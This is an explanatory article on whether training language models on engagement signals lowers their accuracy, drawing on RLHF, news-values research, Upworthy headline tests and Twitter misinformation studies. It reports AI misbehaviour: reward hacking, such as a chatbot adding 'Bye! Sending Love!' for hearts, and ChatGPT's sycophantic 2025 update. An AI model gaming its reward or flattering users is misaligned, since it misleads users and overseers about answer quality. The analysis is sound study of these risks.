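# Does rewarding engaging answers make language models less accurate?

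## How a reward for engagement could favour false claims

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time by predicting which fragment is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing writing, which contains false statements as well as true ones. To turn the program into an assistant such as ChatGPT, companies train it further on judgements of its answers. These judgements come from hired raters, from automatic checks and from the public, through likes, shares, emoji reactions and return visits. A record of such public reactions is called an engagement signal when someone uses it to judge a text.

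Engagement signals are plentiful, cheap to collect, and come from the people the product is for, but they don't directly measure whether an answer is true. People therefore worry that a model rewarded for engagement will drift towards sensational text, which provokes more surprise, fear, outrage or curiosity than the facts support. They have long had the same worry about newspapers, and more recently about social networks. If the model does drift this way, its accuracy falls. Accuracy here means the share of a text's checkable claims that are true, so a model that makes forty claims and gets four wrong is as accurate as one that makes ten and gets one wrong.

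### Training on a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training loop. The company gives the model a prompt, scores the model's responses numerically using one or more reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

People cannot rate millions of responses by hand, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard method. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the fit assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

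$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these chances match the raters' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score new answers without human raters.

In one of their examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma. The other correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the record doesn't include the reason. The rater may have known who was president, or may just have thought the longer, more careful answer looked better. A reward model has to learn from many such records which features raters prefer.

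User reactions can replace raters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether users would give a chatbot's message a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used several labels, the simplest of which counted a message as engaging if the user replied. Neither the "Love" reaction nor the reply measures whether the message was true.

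Developers normally subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, a model may drift far enough to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better. The penalty therefore also limits how far a reward that favours false claims can push the model.

### Four things people call engaging

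Much of the confusion about engagement arises because the word covers at least four properties. An answer can be interesting (its content holds the reader's attention), pleasing (the reader feels good afterwards), persuasive (the reader comes to believe it) or habit-forming (the reader keeps returning to the source).

A reward that put too much weight on interest would favour sensational answers. Too much weight on pleasing users would favour sycophancy, or telling them what they want to hear, which is usually not sensational. A persuasive answer could be false and dull but have a confident tone and a list of references. A habit-forming chatbot may make hardly any factual claims. The ones that Irvine and colleagues studied play friends, mentors and fictional characters, and accuracy is not defined for much of that conversation.

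The signals do not correspond neatly to the four properties either. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, often at the warm close of a conversation, so a heart mostly indicates that a message pleased the user. A reply is more ambiguous, since people also write back when the answer failed them. Return visits are ambiguous too, because a count of them does not show why people came back. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published statement of how its model Claude should behave, distinguishes a trusted friend, to whom people return because the friend adds something to their lives, from a product to which they return out of compulsion.

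### Where accuracy could be lost

The oldest argument is that people who invent a story aren't limited by facts, so they can fill it with whatever readers will find hardest to ignore. Acerbi (2019) makes this case in *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation* and adds that it can happen without anyone intending it, because misinformation sites with dull content get few visitors and may disappear, while lurid ones remain. He coded 260 articles from 26 websites known for hoaxes and false news, looking for seven features that are thought to make stories spread, including threats, disgust, sex and gossip. At least one appeared in 86% of the articles, and negative articles outnumbered positive ones by 128 to 22. Acerbi had no comparison group of true articles, though, so the figures cannot show that false news has more of these features than true news. Supernatural content appeared in only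 about 5% of the articles, which he suggests may be because a hoax still has to be believable.

Readers may also reward what they cannot check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search. They then used a language model to check, in some 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. One step up the study's normalised scale for supporting citations went with about 1.33 times the odds of winning (coefficient 0.285), compared with 1.31 times for irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273). This is a correlation, as the researchers stress, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

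Other voters have judged citations more strictly. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about the scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of answers to research questions marked an answer down when the citations in its text did not match its reference list. Readers can see such a mismatch on the page, but they have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant. That may explain part of the difference, and the kind of reader probably explains some of the rest. If so, a reward based on readers' votes would penalise only the errors they can see.

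Even if readers don't favour false claims, a reward for engagement could make a model less accurate by reducing accuracy's share of the total reward. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, then added a weight for hearts. Setting that weight to 0.3 cut helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%, and the model's helpfulness and safety scores both fell. Neither score measures accuracy, so the experiment shows that goals compete but not whether accuracy suffers. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Its early assessment was that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, combined with other changes, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

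Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the theory behind this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world, a machine raises only some of them, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. They prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the machine's goal ends at its minimum. They illustrate this with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The designer values all four equally, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best balance gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A machine that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. The paper names truthfulness among the values that real engagement metrics miss.

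How far this carries over to language models depends on whether interest and accuracy compete. They sometimes do, when the correct answer is dull. But a writer can often make an answer more interesting without making it less accurate, by finding a better true detail.

### Raising the score without the quality

This problem is called reward hacking, which means raising a score through features that go along with good ratings, without the quality the score was meant to measure. Han and colleagues saw a clear case. When they optimized too strongly for hearts, their model began to end its messages with repetitive lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users tend to give hearts to warm goodbyes, but adding a goodbye does not improve the answer above it.

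Reward models can introduce errors that the raters never made. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while trying to keep the rest the same. They then compared the preferences of four reward models and three general-purpose language models with the majority preference of three human raters. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and the rate was above 50% for reward models judging jargon or vagueness.

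A vague answer makes few claims that anyone could check, so it may score well on accuracy and still be nearly useless. Reward hacking produces whatever raises the score most easily, which may be padding, lists or compliments rather than false claims.

### A worked example

Selection can raise the share of false answers even when nobody prefers falsehood, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a model writes candidate answers that each make one claim, and 90% of them are true. Suppose also that 10% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones are striking enough to make a reader stop. A selector that cannot tell true from false picks a striking answer whenever the candidates include one, and otherwise picks at random.

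Out of 100 typical answers, 90 are true and 9 of those are striking. The other 10 are false and 3 of those are striking. So 3 of the 12 striking answers (25%) are false, compared with 7 of the 88 plain ones (about 8%). With one candidate, the selector picks a false answer 10% of the time. With eight, the chance that none is striking is $0.88^8$, or 36%. The selector picks a striking answer whenever there is one, so it picks a striking answer 64% of the time and a plain one 36% of the time. The share of false picks is therefore $0.64 \times 25\% + 0.36 \times 8\%$, or about 19%.

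| Candidates | Chance that at least one is striking | Share of picks that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 23% | 12% |
| 4 | 40% | 15% |
| 8 | 64% | 19% |
| 16 | 87% | 23% |
| No limit | 100% | 25% |

The limit depends only on the initial share of false answers and the ratio of the rates at which false and true answers are striking. The starting odds of a false answer are 1 to 9. False answers are three times as likely to be striking, so the odds become 3 to 9, a false share of 25%. If true and false answers were equally likely to be striking, the ratio would be 1 and selection would not reduce accuracy, however many candidates there were. If 30% of true answers and 10% of false ones were striking, choosing the striking answer would improve accuracy, and the false share would fall towards 3.6%.

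If a checker first removes 80% of the false answers, striking or not, the selector is left with 90 true and 2 false answers from the original 100. Of these, 9 true and 0.6 false answers are striking, so the limit falls to 0.6 out of 9.6, or 6.25%. That is better than the 10% the model started with, but nearly three times the 2.2% that a random pick from the checked answers would give. The selector still favours false answers as strongly as before, but there are fewer of them to select.

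Picking the best of several candidates is a real technique, usually called best-of-n. Irvine and colleagues showed users the top-scoring response, and Han and colleagues used the best of four to update their model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that under some conditions best-of-n gives the same results in the limit as training on the reward. They compare its weakness to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner's score is too high. They describe a pattern in which true quality first rises with the number of candidates and later falls, though they also allow for cases in which it falls from the start. In the example above, accuracy starts falling when a second candidate is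 added. Overall quality might still rise for a while if readers get real value from striking answers that are true.

One-off selection can only choose among existing answers, while training changes which answers the model writes next. If the model came to invent striking claims more often, the ratio would grow and 25% would no longer be a ceiling. The penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages this change.

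This argument depends on the figures of 10% and 30%, which are made up. We would need evidence on whether real readers find false claims more striking than true ones, and by how much. Even if they do, training may not lead models to make false claims, because a model can also earn a heart from a user with a cheerful goodbye.

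## What editors choose and what readers click: news values from 1965 to headline tests

For sixty years, journalism researchers have studied what makes a report striking. They have done much less research on whether striking reports are more often false, although the argument above depends on both. Far more happens in a day than a newspaper can print, so editors have to choose what to report. Researchers call the editors' criteria, such as unexpectedness or conflict, news values.

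### The twelve factors

Galtung and Ruge (1965) drew up the best-known list in *The Structure of Foreign News*. They wanted to know how events abroad become news at home, and compared the world to a set of radio stations all broadcasting at once. Someone turning the dial will tend to stop at a signal that is strong, clear or familiar. From this comparison and what they called common-sense psychology, they derived eight factors that they expected to work in any culture. They then added four (the last four in the table) that they thought important at least in the north-western corner of the world.

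| Factor | An event is more likely to become news if |
|---|---|
| Frequency | it unfolds in the time between two issues of the paper |
| Threshold | it is large or intense, or suddenly becomes more so |
| Unambiguity | it has one clear meaning |
| Meaningfulness | it is culturally close to the audience, or affects them |
| Consonance | it fits what people expect or want to happen |
| Unexpectedness | it is unpredictable or rare |
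| Continuity | it is already in the news |
| Composition | it balances the other items on the page |
| Elite nations | it involves powerful countries |
| Elite people | it involves prominent people |
| Persons | a reporter can tell it as the act of particular individuals |
| Negativity | its consequences are bad |

Galtung and Ruge reconciled consonance and unexpectedness, which seem to contradict each other, by arguing that an event has to be surprising within what the audience already finds familiar and plausible. One of their examples was a military coup in Latin America, which is sudden but also what foreign readers expect from the region.

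Galtung and Ruge explained the preference for bad news mostly through their other news factors. A house takes much longer to build than to burn down, so only the fire fits between two issues of a daily paper. People also agree more readily on what is bad than on what is good. Setbacks are more surprising where people take progress for granted, so Galtung and Ruge predicted that a society in steady decline would over-report good news. Bad news can also be more useful. Looking back on the study, Galtung (2020) gave the example of a driver who hears on the radio that a boulder is blocking the road around the next sharp turn.

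### How the factors combine

If an event gets one point for each of the 12 factors it has, it can score from 0 to 12. Galtung and Ruge's additivity hypothesis is that events with higher scores are more likely to become news. Their complementarity hypothesis is that an event low on one factor must be high on another to become news, and their exclusion hypothesis is that an event low on both will not. If six points are enough, an event can score exactly six in 924 ways, and they thought this variety might be why the public doesn't notice the factors.

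Selection alone can produce complementarity. Suppose that half of all events are negative and half involve elite people, with no connection between the two. If editors drop only the events that are neither negative nor about the elite, every remaining story about ordinary people is negative, compared with half of the stories about the elite. A reader would wrongly conclude that ordinary people attract more trouble than the elite.

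To look for such patterns, Galtung and Ruge collected 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers. The cuttings covered the crises in the Congo and Cuba in July 1960 and in Cyprus in March and early April 1964. About 87% of the material came from four foreign news agencies, so the results reflect more than Norwegian taste. Galtung and Ruge scored each positive context in which a group of people was mentioned as +1 and each negative one as −1, then averaged the scores for each group. In the Cyprus coverage, the British top leader averaged +0.39, other members of the British elite −0.20 and ordinary Britons −0.33. Across all nine nationalities and groups, 23 of 27 such comparisons showed the predicted link between lower rank and worse news. The results did not clearly support a further prediction, that more distant nations would appear in a more negative light.

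The study's main weakness is that it covered only printed stories, so it can't rule out that ordinary people really were involved in worse events than their leaders during these crises. *International News*, a later critique in the same journal, objects that most tests of the theory neglect data from outside the media, and adds that the theory as a whole may be impossible to disprove. Galtung and Ruge themselves wrote that their article "hypothesizes rather than demonstrates" that the factors exist.

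### Skewed pictures and false sentences

Galtung and Ruge also had a theory of how news changes on its way to the reader. Events with more of the factors are more likely to be chosen, which they called selection. Once an item is chosen, "what makes it newsworthy according to the factors will be accentuated", which they called distortion. Both repeat at every step between the event and the reader, which they called replication. They counted seven or eight steps for a typical foreign story, from the journalist in the field to the person laying out the page.

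Selection and distortion mislead readers in different ways. Suppose that 5% of the events in a country are violent, and that everyone in the chain is twice as likely to pass on a violent event as a peaceful one. Violent events make up about 10% of the reports after one step, 30% after three and 87% after seven. The reader gets a badly skewed picture of the country, even though every report may be true. Suppose instead that people pass on everything, but each adds 10% to the number of injured. After seven steps, 100 injured people are falsely reported as 195.

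An accuracy score detects exaggeration but not a misleading selection of facts. A language model that described a country through true but untypical stories about violence would still score 100%. Rewarding engagement could encourage exaggeration or misleading selection, and evidence that it encourages one is not evidence that it encourages the other.

Galtung and Ruge could use their cuttings to study selection but not to test for distortion, because they had no independent record of what had really happened. They suggested that distortion would be worst in papers that want a mass circulation, where everyone in the news chain will probably anticipate the next person's reaction and push both selection and distortion further. They also suspected that drama leads to more drama, because the more dramatic a story already is, the more a paper has to add before readers notice any difference.

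### British newspapers in 1999 and 2014

The list became a standard reference, though few people had checked it against ordinary news. In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) tested it on 1,276 stories from the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph*. Each was the most prominent story on its page, and together they covered every issue from March 1999. Unambiguity was the most common factor, found in 589 stories (46%), while 588 involved elite people. Something negative appeared in 454 stories (36%) and something unexpected in only 276 (22%). Harcup and O'Neill thought surprise might be uncommon because so much news comes from diaries and prearranged events.

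The coding involved many judgement calls. The category "elite people" included both the President of the United States and the Spice Girls. One newspaper presented parts of the government's budget as good news, while another presented them as bad. Unambiguity was the hardest to code, because journalists learn to open a story with one clear angle whether or not the event has one. Harcup and O'Neill found many clear-cut stories about matters that were probably far from simple, including NATO's bombing of Serbia.

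Harcup and O'Neill concluded that news factors may reveal more about how journalists cover a story than about why they chose it. A count of factors in finished stories therefore reflects both choice and coverage. Leaving out the doubt about an uncertain event can turn a true account into a false one, but Harcup and O'Neill did not check the stories against the events, so we can't tell from their figures how often this happened.

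In 2001, Harcup and O'Neill proposed a new list of ten news values, including entertainment. That category had to be broad enough to cover stories such as the *Sun*'s page on how the budget would affect characters in the soap opera *Coronation Street*.

Fifteen years later, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) tested their own list in *What is news?*. They coded 711 page leads from ten British newspapers in November 2014, and 25 of the year's most shared stories from British news sites, ten shared on Facebook and fifteen on Twitter. They could assign several news values to the same story.

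| News value | Page leads (of 711) | Most shared stories (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 442 (62%) | 14 (56%) |
| Surprise | 345 (49%) | 16 (64%) |
| Entertainment | 332 (47%) | 17 (68%) |
| Follow-up to earlier news | 221 (31%) | 9 (36%) |
| Power elite | 216 (30%) | 3 (12%) |
| Relevance to the audience | 209 (29%) | 8 (32%) |
| Magnitude | 165 (23%) | 7 (28%) |
| Celebrity | 145 (20%) | 5 (20%) |
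| Good news | 137 (19%) | 5 (20%) |
| Newspaper's own agenda | 51 (7%) | 2 (8%) |

The widest gaps are in entertainment, which was more common among the shared stories, and in the power elite, which was less common. Bad news was common in both columns. The comparison is rough because the sample has only 25 stories, all of them widely shared. Without stories that few people shared, it can't show what made these spread. The top story on Facebook, with 586,250 shares, likes and comments, featured pictures of a frozen lighthouse in Michigan. A story like that can be striking without making any false claims.

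Harcup and O'Neill expanded their list to fifteen values, adding exclusivity, conflict, audio-visuals, drama and "shareability". A story is shareable if people in the newsroom think it is likely to generate shares and comments on social media. Shareability is therefore a forecast of how an audience will react, like the output of a reward model, whereas surprise and magnitude are at least partly properties of an event. Harcup and O'Neill found it hard to say what makes a story shareable, and borrowed a description from Janine Gibson, a former editor of the *Guardian*'s website, as "stuff that makes you laugh and stuff that makes you angry". They also pointed out that people sometimes share a story because they disapprove of it.

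Like the 1999 counts, these figures describe which stories editors and readers favoured. They contain no measure of whether the stories were true.

### Letting readers pick the headline

By 2014 some editors could use data on clicks to judge what readers wanted. Harcup and O'Neill cite Welbers and colleagues (2015), who found that audience clicks affected news selection at the five largest newspapers in the Netherlands. The American website Upworthy, launched in 2012, built its whole operation around A/B tests, which show randomly chosen users different versions of something and compare their behaviour.

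Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Upworthy's staff looked for online material that they thought could reach more people with better packaging. They wrote several headlines for each item, sometimes with different images, and picked the most promising to test. The website showed each visitor one version at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Editors watched the results, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and chose a version for the whole site. They sometimes chose a version that didn't have the most clicks, but otherwise this was best-of-n selection with clicks as the score.

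It worked extremely well for a time. Matias and colleagues report that by the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than articles from all mainstream American media combined. Other publishers copied the style. In 2015 one of Upworthy's founders apologised for having "kind of" broken the internet, and the following year Facebook changed its feed to make such headlines less visible.

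*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes a headline test for a story about gas drilling and New York's water. A plain headline about the city's last chance to preserve its water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 views (0.56%). The winning headline, which called Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking", got 34 clicks from 2,734 views (1.24%). Its claim is hard to believe if taken literally, so readers seem to have rewarded an exaggeration in this test.

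But in the other test that Ye and colleagues reproduce, a headline claiming that people with an older brother are more likely to be gay lost to one promising a cartoon to reassure people who are afraid of gay people. The headline with the factual claim got 41 clicks from 4,080 views, and the one promising a cartoon got 120 from 4,155. Two tests are too few to show which pattern is more common.

### What negative words do to click rates

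*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used the archive to measure the effect of emotional language. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before they saw the main data, which made it harder to choose an analysis that favoured their hypotheses. After filtering, they had 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words using a standard word list, then estimated how the proportion of each related to the click rate among headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity.

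In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one negative word would raise the average headline from 139 clicks per 10,000 views to about 142. The direction of the effect is well supported. It held with two other dictionaries of positive and negative words, and it appeared on a site that marketed itself as a source of positive news. The paper began as two, according to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, a press article from the Munich university where one of the researchers works. Separate teams had submitted almost identical results from the same data to the same journal in the same week.

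In about 22% of the archive's tests, visitors were probably not assigned to headlines at random. Matias (2024) explains that between June 2013 and January 2014, a system for handling heavy traffic had probably shown everybody one version of a headline for a while, then the next. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly the same results as before. So did Gligorić and colleagues, who had compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and also found that negative emotion words attracted clicks.

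Another limit is that Upworthy randomised whole headlines, but its writers chose the words in them. A headline containing "awful" may differ from its rivals in other ways that attract clicks, and adjusting for length and complexity won't remove all of those differences. The 2.3% is therefore better evidence about headlines that contain negative words than about the effect of adding a negative word to an existing headline.

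As Robertson and colleagues had predicted, sad words raised the click rate and joyful ones lowered it. Contrary to their predictions, words associated with fear lowered it slightly, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Earlier studies had linked both fear and anger to sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share in front of others, with their reputation in mind. If so, rewarding clicks would push a writer towards different emotions than rewarding shares would.

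The effect of a single word is also too small for an editor to notice. An average version in the archive got about 3,600 views and 54 clicks. One negative word would add about one click, while chance typically moves the count by about seven. An editor picking the winner of one test would mostly be responding to larger differences and to luck. A model trained on thousands of tests, like the headline generators discussed later, could learn a preference that no editor would see.

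These tests kept the story fixed and varied the wording, so they are evidence about how writers treat a story, not which events they select. Readers slightly favoured negative wording, but that doesn't show they favour exaggeration, because nobody compared the headlines with the articles, and a negative word is sometimes the accurate one. Some winning headlines hardly make a claim. In one of Robertson's examples, the best performer revealed only that the writer had known which one a girl would pick and that "it still crushed me".

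### Clickbait as a style

Headlines like that one withhold the facts to make readers click. People call this clickbait, but they also use the word for headlines that overstate the facts. In its experiments, *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* compares each type separately with accurate headlines. The difference matters a lot for accuracy, because a question makes no claim that could be wrong.

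The style of headline that withholds information has spread well beyond Upworthy. In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) tracked about 40 million English-language headlines over two decades, from outlets including the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia. They used Upworthy as the model of clickbait and the titles of scientific preprints as its opposite. According to *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, headlines grew longer and more negative, and used more pronouns and more question words such as "how" and "why". Full sentences became more common than noun phrases such as "Earthquake in Myanmar". On most measures, headlines at both quality papers and tabloids moved closer to Upworthy's.

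Nickl argues that this happened through a kind of cultural selection, in which features that attract clicks become more common even if nobody plans it. The data are consistent with that, but the study only observed a trend and did not vary anyone's incentives. The institute also lists cheaper online production and a general change in style as possible causes. Whatever the cause, the trend is in style, and a headline like "Earthquake in Myanmar" is no less true when an editor turns it into a full sentence. Lorenz-Spreen worries about a more indirect effect, that if respectable papers adopt the style of manipulative ones, readers will find it harder to tell them apart.

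It isn't certain that clickbait still attracts readers. Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021), in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, found that clickbait made people no more curious than ordinary headlines. *Clickbait headlines might not lure readers as much, may confuse AI*, from Penn State, describes two experiments. In the first, 150 people each saw either a traditional headline or one with a typical clickbait feature, such as a question, a list or a superlative. The differences were not significant, and if anything people preferred the traditional headlines. The second, with 249 people, used headlines a former journalist wrote on a single political topic, and clickbait had no dramatic advantage.

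These results conflict less with Upworthy's than they seem to. The larger experiment had about 31 people in each of its eight conditions. Researchers would need around two million views per headline to reliably detect the effect of one negative word on Upworthy's click rate in a single test. So the experiments can rule out a large advantage for clickbait but not a small one. Readers may also have changed in the meantime. Molina and colleagues suggest that clickbait has become too common to stand out, and Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's own headlines drew fewer clicks as the years went on. Rewarding clicks may therefore favour a style only until readers tire of it.

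In a third study, Molina's team ran headlines through four clickbait-detection programs. The programs agreed only 47% of the time, although three linked some features, such as lists, to higher engagement. Sundar concluded that clickbait is more complicated than researchers had thought, and that fake news "might be a completely different ballgame". The headlines in the first experiment had come from both reliable and unreliable sources, so a headline's style did not establish whether its story was true. To test whether falsehood itself attracts attention, researchers have to identify the false stories before they count reactions.

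## Why false stories spread faster on Twitter, and what the finding does not show

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, compared how true and false claims spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They found that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) described this as conventional wisdom. If false claims spread more because readers like them better, then rewarding a language model for readers' reactions would teach it to make false claims.

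Vosoughi and colleagues counted any claim asserted on Twitter as "news", whether it came from a newspaper or a stranger with a doctored photograph. They chose not to rely on a list of reputable outlets because Americans disagree about which outlets are reputable.

### Tracing the stories

The researchers started from the archives of six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and sorted the verdicts into true, false and mixed. When two organisations had checked the same story, they agreed 95% to 98% of the time. In the remaining cases, one had rated the story mixed and the other had rated it true or false.

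Twitter users sometimes answer a dubious tweet with a link to a fact-check. Vosoughi and colleagues collected these replies, found the tweets being answered, and confirmed that each fact-check addressed the same claim as the tweet. They then searched Twitter's archive for other tweets with the same picture, link or text. An original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it form a cascade, so if ten people independently tweet the same story, it has ten cascades. The final data had about 126,000 cascades involving about 3 million people. These cascades came from only 2,448 stories, of which 1,699 were false, 490 true and 259 mixed.

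Suppose two people retweet a post, four people retweet those two, and one person retweets one of the four. This cascade's size is eight, counting the author. Its depth is three, because the longest chain has three retweets, and its maximum breadth is four. The researchers also measured how quickly cascades reached a given size or depth.

Twitter's data link every retweet only to the original author, so the researchers had to infer who retweeted from whom. Someone who didn't follow the author but followed an earlier retweeter had probably seen the story through that retweeter. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that such reconstructions become less reliable as cascades grow. This affects measures of depth and breadth but not size, because counting the people who retweeted a story doesn't require knowing whom they got it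 from.

### How large the difference was

True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, and the largest false one had 46,895. Dividing the totals in the paper's supplement gives an average of about 43 users for false cascades and 8 for true ones.

A few very large cascades dominate these averages. Most tweets in the study, true or false, got no retweets, according to the counts in the supplement.

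| Cascades | False, with at least one retweet | True, with at least one retweet |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 39% | 25% |
| Politics | 63% | 37% |
| Other topics | 26% | 18% |

False stories had an advantage in both politics and other topics, so the overall difference isn't just due to one group having more political stories. Vosoughi and colleagues also found that users who spread false stories had fewer followers, were less active and had newer accounts, all of which should have limited the stories' spread.

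To allow for such differences, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 3.7 million occasions on which someone could have retweeted a story, adjusting for the original author's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Falsehood had a coefficient of 0.535, which multiplies the odds of a retweet by $e^{0.535}$, or about 1.7. The well-known claim that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted comes from this result, but the 70% applies to odds, not probability. If a true story had a 1% chance of a retweet, a false one would have a 1.7% chance, but if the true story's chance were 50%, the false one's would be only 63%.

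Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that people, not bots, cause false stories to spread faster. They used a program that scores accounts from 0 to 1 by how automated they look, and removed the 13.2% that scored 0.5 or more. When they put these accounts back, true and false cascades grew by similar proportions, and false stories still spread faster.

That conclusion is somewhat less secure than it sounds. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.4, they removed 27% of accounts. The share of cascades with a retweet was then 26% for false stories and 21% for true ones, so the gap shrank from 13 percentage points to about 5. False stories were still more likely to be retweeted, as the researchers emphasise. But accounts that look somewhat automated, including some run by real people, seem to have contributed a good part of the original gap.

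### Measuring novelty

Journalists have long favored unexpected stories, and Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was similarly helping false stories spread. They tested for it by looking at how much a message differs from what its reader has recently seen.

They began with 4,769 users who had retweeted a story, 3,870 of them a false one and 899 a true one. For these users they sampled 24,577 tweets that the accounts they followed had posted in the previous 60 days. They then trained a topic model on 10 million tweets. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, in this case 200 of them, and describes any text as a mixture of these topics. Finally, they compared the mixture for the story each user retweeted, $\Gamma_r$, with the mixture for the earlier tweets, $\Gamma_b$. One of their three measures was

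$$1-\cos(\Gamma_r,\Gamma_b)$$

which is 0 when the two mixtures are identical and 1 when they have no topics in common.

If a user's earlier tweets were 70% sport, 20% politics and 10% health, a story that is 60% sport, 30% politics and 10% health scores 0.02 for novelty. A story that is 10% sport, 10% politics and 80% health scores 0.72. False stories were more novel than true ones on this measure and on the other two, which also compare mixtures of topics.

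These measures detect a change of subject rather than a surprising claim. For the sports fan above, a routine notice about flu vaccines would score as highly novel, while a false report that the national team's captain had died would not, because it is about sport. The sample was also small, with only about five earlier tweets per user to represent two months of reading. Errors for individual users would partly average out over thousands of people, but the two groups still contained different people, who may have had different reading habits.

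To find out whether users noticed the novelty, the researchers measured the emotions expressed in replies. They used a dictionary that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions, along with a similar list of hashtags, and calculated each emotion's share of the matches. Replies to false stories expressed more disgust and more surprise, with surprise showing the largest difference. Replies to true stories expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust, by smaller margins. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that false rumours on Twitter themselves contained more words associated with disgust, fear and surprise than true ones did.

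A surprised reply may come from someone who doesn't believe the story. Replies to false stories contained 13% more words of disagreement, and the researchers had found many of the stories through replies that linked to a fact-check. Some of the disgust may therefore have been at the falsehood. The people who replied may also have reacted differently from the people who retweeted.

### From "more novel" to "spread because novel"

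Novelty can explain why false stories spread faster only if false stories are more novel, novel stories get more retweets, and the difference in novelty is large enough to account for the difference in spread. The study's measurements support only the first of these. The novelty analysis included only stories that users had retweeted, so it did not compare them with stories the same users saw and ignored.

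The statistical model behind the 70% figure didn't include novelty either. If adding it had shrunk the coefficient for falsehood from 0.535 to nearly zero, the case for novelty as the explanation would be much stronger. Vosoughi and colleagues accept that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets" or that it is the only reason false stories got more of them. False political stories, which spread the most, may have had other advantages, such as making people angry at their opponents.

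### Stories that fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers don't pick stories at random. They have little reason to investigate a true report that nobody doubts, so the 490 true stories are probably odder or more disputed than ordinary true news. They may also check a false story because it is already popular, which would exaggerate the advantage of false stories.

Vosoughi and colleagues therefore built a second sample. They ran a rumour-detection program on about 3 million tweets from 2016 until it flagged 300 candidates. Three students then discarded the ones that weren't rumours or that a fact-checker had already covered, and researched the remaining 169. The students worked separately, and all three agreed on 90% of the cascades. In this sample, 27% of false cascades and 16% of true ones had at least one retweet. The largest false cascade had 1,565 users, and the largest true one had 128.

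This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not create the result. However, 169 rumours is a small number, and the researchers acknowledge that both samples may under-represent stories that hardly spread. Both samples also consist of rumours, so neither shows how false rumours compare with ordinary accurate reporting, such as election results or weather warnings.

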